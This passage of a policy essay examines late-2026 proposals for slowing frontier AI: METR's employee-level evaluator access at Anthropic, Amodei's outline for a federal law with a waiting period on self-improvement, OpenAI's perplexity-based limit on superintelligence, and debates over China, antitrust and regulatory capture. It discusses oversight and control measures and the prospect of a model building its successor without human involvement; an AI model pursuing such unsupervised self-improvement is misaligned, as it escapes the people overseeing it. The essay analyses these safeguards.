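A month later Anthropic gave six METR employees laptops, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. They could not see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can remove information in predefined categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, as long as it does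 not reveal what was removed. Other evaluators have less freedom. For example, SecureBio, which reviews Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological risks, needs the company's approval to publish.

On 5 November the arrangement produced METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Any limit on recursive self-improvement would depend on this kind of information. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain.

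Anthropic's reason is fair, because publishing methods that speed up AI research would defeat the purpose of slowing it. But withholding them means the public has to trust METR's judgment without seeing most of the evidence. A government agency with secure facilities could examine the full version, much as Winter and Bullock propose for other sensitive safety information.

The evaluators' independence is also in doubt. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says they should neither hold shares in the company they evaluate nor depend on it financially. But Anthropic and OpenAI currently choose who evaluates them. Reuters reported in October that both had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, although Anthropic became more flexible as talks continued. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), only METR had reached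 the highest level of access.

Six independent researchers cannot read everything at Anthropic. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, calls the arrangement a pilot. He argues that the comparison with banks works against Anthropic, because large banks have teams of examiners, rotating staff and decades of practice. Even so, evaluators who can choose which records to open are harder to mislead than those who see only what the company selects, and six are enough to test whether the method works.

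### The November essay and Anthropic's delay

On 30 November Amodei moved from voluntary promises to legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gave an early outline of a federal law with five elements:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or started using one internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
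- Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A company would have to wait before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones.
- The law would also control the pace more directly. It could cap the computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable, or it could stop them from going beyond set levels of capability without matching safeguards.

Amodei prefers capability levels to a cap on computing power, and would have an agency set them. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, prefers the cap. An inspector can count chips and the hours they run, whereas experts may disagree for months about whether a safeguard is good enough. But researchers keep finding ways to do more with the same computing power, so an agency would have to keep lowering the cap.

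The government would have to make similar judgments when deciding whether to block a model. Amodei wants a well-defined procedure to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions, like the June order that forced Anthropic to switch off two models. Lifland doubts that anyone can avoid disputed decisions while the science of risk assessment is so immature. He still wants the government to have the power to block models, since the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the public's risks against their own profits.

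Amodei also announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model acquires its basic abilities. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that the company had moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to work on security, safeguards and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 other employees. The company had also fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Amodei said that no safety incident had caused the delay, and that he would extend it if he was dissatisfied with progress by January. Smaller research projects continued and would make up for some of the lost time.

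### A speed limit on self-improvement

Companies already use AI to write code and filter training data, and Amodei does not object to that. He wants to prevent a model from building its successor with no human involvement or understanding. He says AI cannot do this yet but may be able to soon. A law that simply banned self-improvement would be very hard to apply, because many degrees of automation lie between these extremes.

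Amodei proposes a waiting period. A company that finishes a frontier model significantly more capable than earlier ones would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to make later models more capable. An agency could extend the wait, and there would be narrow exceptions for safety work. The delay would give people time to study each new model before it influences the next. Amodei compares it to the control rods that slow the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

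To detect a breach, someone would have to know when a model finished training, how capable it was and what the staff used it for during the wait. Embedded evaluators could check the dates and the use against the company's internal records. Capability would be harder to judge. A company could make ten small improvements, none significant on its own, and never trigger the rule. The exception for safety work could also become a loophole, since a tool that finds mistakes in training code helps make a model both safer and more capable.

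Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress. He used its model to estimate how much time the rule would gain. The table gives his median estimates.

| Waiting period | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5–5 months |
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

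The estimates for the longer wait assume that it begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement, which Lifland calls generous. He also stresses that all the figures are very uncertain. The delay is modest partly because researchers can keep using the previous model during the wait, so work on each new generation loses only the extra help that the newest model would have given.

The same model estimates the effect of Anthropic's six-week postponement at only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. Amodei calls the postponement "very substantial", according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both could be right, because a company can lose customers by postponing for six weeks even if its researchers keep working and reach dangerous capabilities almost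 as soon as they otherwise would have.

### OpenAI's limit on superintelligence

A few hours after Amodei's second essay appeared, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. They proposed a limit on how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become. The limit would apply even to a perfectly aligned system, because people might be unable to control something they could not understand. It could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable.

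A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before developing a model beyond each level of capability. Altman and Brockman want the test for the first level to be monitorability, meaning how well people can follow what a model is doing. This seems a sensible place to start, given the testers' difficulties with Astra.

They propose to define the levels mainly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. If a model gives the correct pieces of a passage the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, then

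perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A model that always gives the correct next piece of text a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. Better models have lower scores. OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ and has published its progress on it. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* traces the idea to an essay of 22 November in which Pachocki called for shared measures of progress.

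Pachocki concedes that scores are hard to compare between companies. One difficulty is that different models divide text into different pieces, called tokens. Suppose two models both give a word a probability of one in sixteen. If the first model treats the word as a single token, its perplexity is 16. If the second splits the word into two tokens and gives each a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4, although it predicted the word no better. Companies could solve this by scoring the same passage per character, but they would still need to agree on a passage that none of their models had seen in training.

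Perplexity also does not measure improvements that come from letting a model reason step by step. A company could use this method to make a model much better at hacking without changing its perplexity score. Outsiders also cannot check the scores OpenAI has published, because the company calculated them with its own internal code.

Altman and Brockman did not specify what score would count as human-level, who would set the limits or what would happen to a company that ignored them. In a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called the proposal a high-level idea whose details would matter a lot. Amodei's outline is more specific. It names who would test models and gives the government the power to stop them.

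### Whether a slowdown needs China

Lifland supports most of Amodei's outline but thinks it would provide far too little time. He believes nobody is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligent system, so reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years. America's lead over China is much shorter than that. He therefore wants American companies to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that they are serious, while the government tries hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China's leaders were determined to race anyway, he would want the companies to resume development, but only as fast as necessary to stay ahead.

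Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He does not want authoritarian states to build the most powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from the technology, and he believes careful companies can make the risks very small. He and Lifland disagree mostly about how hard alignment is, which no experiment has settled.

But Amodei's own figures support part of Lifland's argument. He hopes for an extra year or two, but says American companies' models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A slowdown in America alone would use up that lead before it provided the time he wants. He therefore wants to slow China as well by restricting its supply of advanced chips. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, names three bills on chips and related equipment that Amodei supports: MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. If the restrictions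 worked, the lead might grow enough to allow a longer slowdown.

The restrictions could also make an agreement with China harder to reach. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the Chinese newspaper Global Times described Amodei's September plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI development and preserve American dominance. As with the Baruch Plan, each side would want the other to sacrifice something first. Lifland's pause would show good faith, but a Chinese government that doubted it would last could use the time to catch up.

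President Trump, whose government would have to negotiate any agreement, rejected the September call for a slowdown. Alberto quotes him as saying "whoever wins AI wins". Altman replied indirectly that Trump could win the Nobel Peace Prize. An employee letter or an essay cannot overcome Trump's refusal, but companies can still slow down voluntarily and states can still pass their own laws.

### Competition and the law against cartels

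Even without competition from China, each company would have to worry about the others. Freedom Bunker, which is hostile to Amodei's plan, points out that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. A company that holds back while a rival releases models this quickly may lose customers, investors and researchers. If the most careful companies fell far enough behind, less careful ones would decide how to build the most powerful models.

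An agreement among the companies would remove this disadvantage, but it might be illegal. American antitrust law exists partly to stop competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce, and a joint pause could be treated as such an agreement. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that the law might prevent a coordinated halt. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, had argued that the mere risk of an investigation could deter companies from testing models together or sharing information, even when this would clearly benefit the public. He thinks antitrust policy can allow such cooperation without giving up its main principles.

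Amodei accepts that some kinds of coordination would need government support. If Congress required every frontier company to observe the same waiting period, they could all wait without making deals with their rivals or falling behind them. The law would not bind companies abroad, so the worry about China would remain.

### Whether the rules would protect incumbents

Many critics think Anthropic wants regulation because it would hurt smaller competitors. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares this to established drug companies designing an approval process so expensive that makers of generic drugs could not enter the market. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, similarly argued that regulation favors firms that can afford large legal teams. He also complained that Amodei wrote at length about aligning AI but never about aligning the officials who would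 have the power to switch it off.

The critics have some evidence. Someone leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress in October, and one of the company's lobbyists then promised revisions, partly on whether federal rules would override state laws. Anthropic had also just raised $81.3 billion in its initial public offering, so its executives had a strong interest in how investors and legislators saw the company.

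In reply, the economist Alex Tabarrok argues that real regulatory capture tends to happen slowly and behind closed doors, whereas the debate about AI is public. Amodei's November outline would also let states go further than the federal law in most areas, and would leave companies that obeyed the law open to lawsuits for harm they caused. A company seeking protection would probably leave out these terms. Mowshowitz agrees with both, though he would let federal law override the states on more ordinary matters such as deepfakes and content labelling.

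Neither side can prove what Anthropic's motives are, but legislators can ask what each rule would cost a new competitor without knowing them. Embedded evaluators and repeated audits would be a heavy burden on a small firm, so the law could apply only to companies with the most capable models. It would still be more expensive for a challenger to become one of those companies. If a public agency chose the evaluators and set the capability levels, the leading companies would have less chance to write the requirements around their own methods.

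### What governments can already require

While Amodei's proposals were still an outline, a few weaker rules were already in place. California and the European Union required companies to report serious incidents, and Illinois had passed SB 315, although its mandatory audits had not yet begun. These laws mainly required companies to assess and report risks, and none set a waiting period before companies could use a new model to help build the next one.

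The federal government chose a voluntary agreement. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. Nobody can enforce it in court. It did give companies a public promise to cite, as Anthropic did when it announced METR's access two weeks later. However, Anthropic had already made that commitment in Amodei's first essay, so the accord was probably not the reason it gave METR access.

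The United States and China also agreed in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Amodei welcomed it. The channel could help either government find out quickly whether a strange attack was an accident, but it does not oblige them to slow development or admit inspectors.

Congress might override the requirements in California and Illinois, and companies would then have fewer duties if the federal requirements were weaker. Amodei opposed a 2025 attempt to override state laws without introducing federal rules in exchange. His outline would leave the state laws mostly intact.

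### What the public has decided

Rodriguez reports that two-thirds of Americans, across the political spectrum, think AI is moving too fast. This gives politicians some reason to act, but it does not show which policy people would support, or whether they would still want a slowdown if it delayed new medicines or helped China catch up. In 1945, most Americans thought the secret of the atomic bomb would not last, but they disagreed about what to do instead.

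Company staff have had a more visible influence than the public. Amodei took the phrase "pacing the frontier" from the July letter, and some of its signatories were senior enough to help decide what their companies would do. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that the industry was building systems it might be unable to control, drew further attention to the issue by resigning days before Amodei's first essay. These people understand the technology well, but they are unelected and most of them earn their living from it.

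Amodei argues that slowing down would give the public more time to deliberate. Altman and Brockman write that society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence, but they don't say how. The Cambridge review board had a specific question to answer, and the city council had halted the disputed research until the board answered it. A citizens' panel on AI could have a similar role if a government asked it a specific question, such as how long the waiting period should be, and agreed not to set the rule until the panel reported. Meanwhile, Anthropic will decide for itself in January whether to start training its next model.
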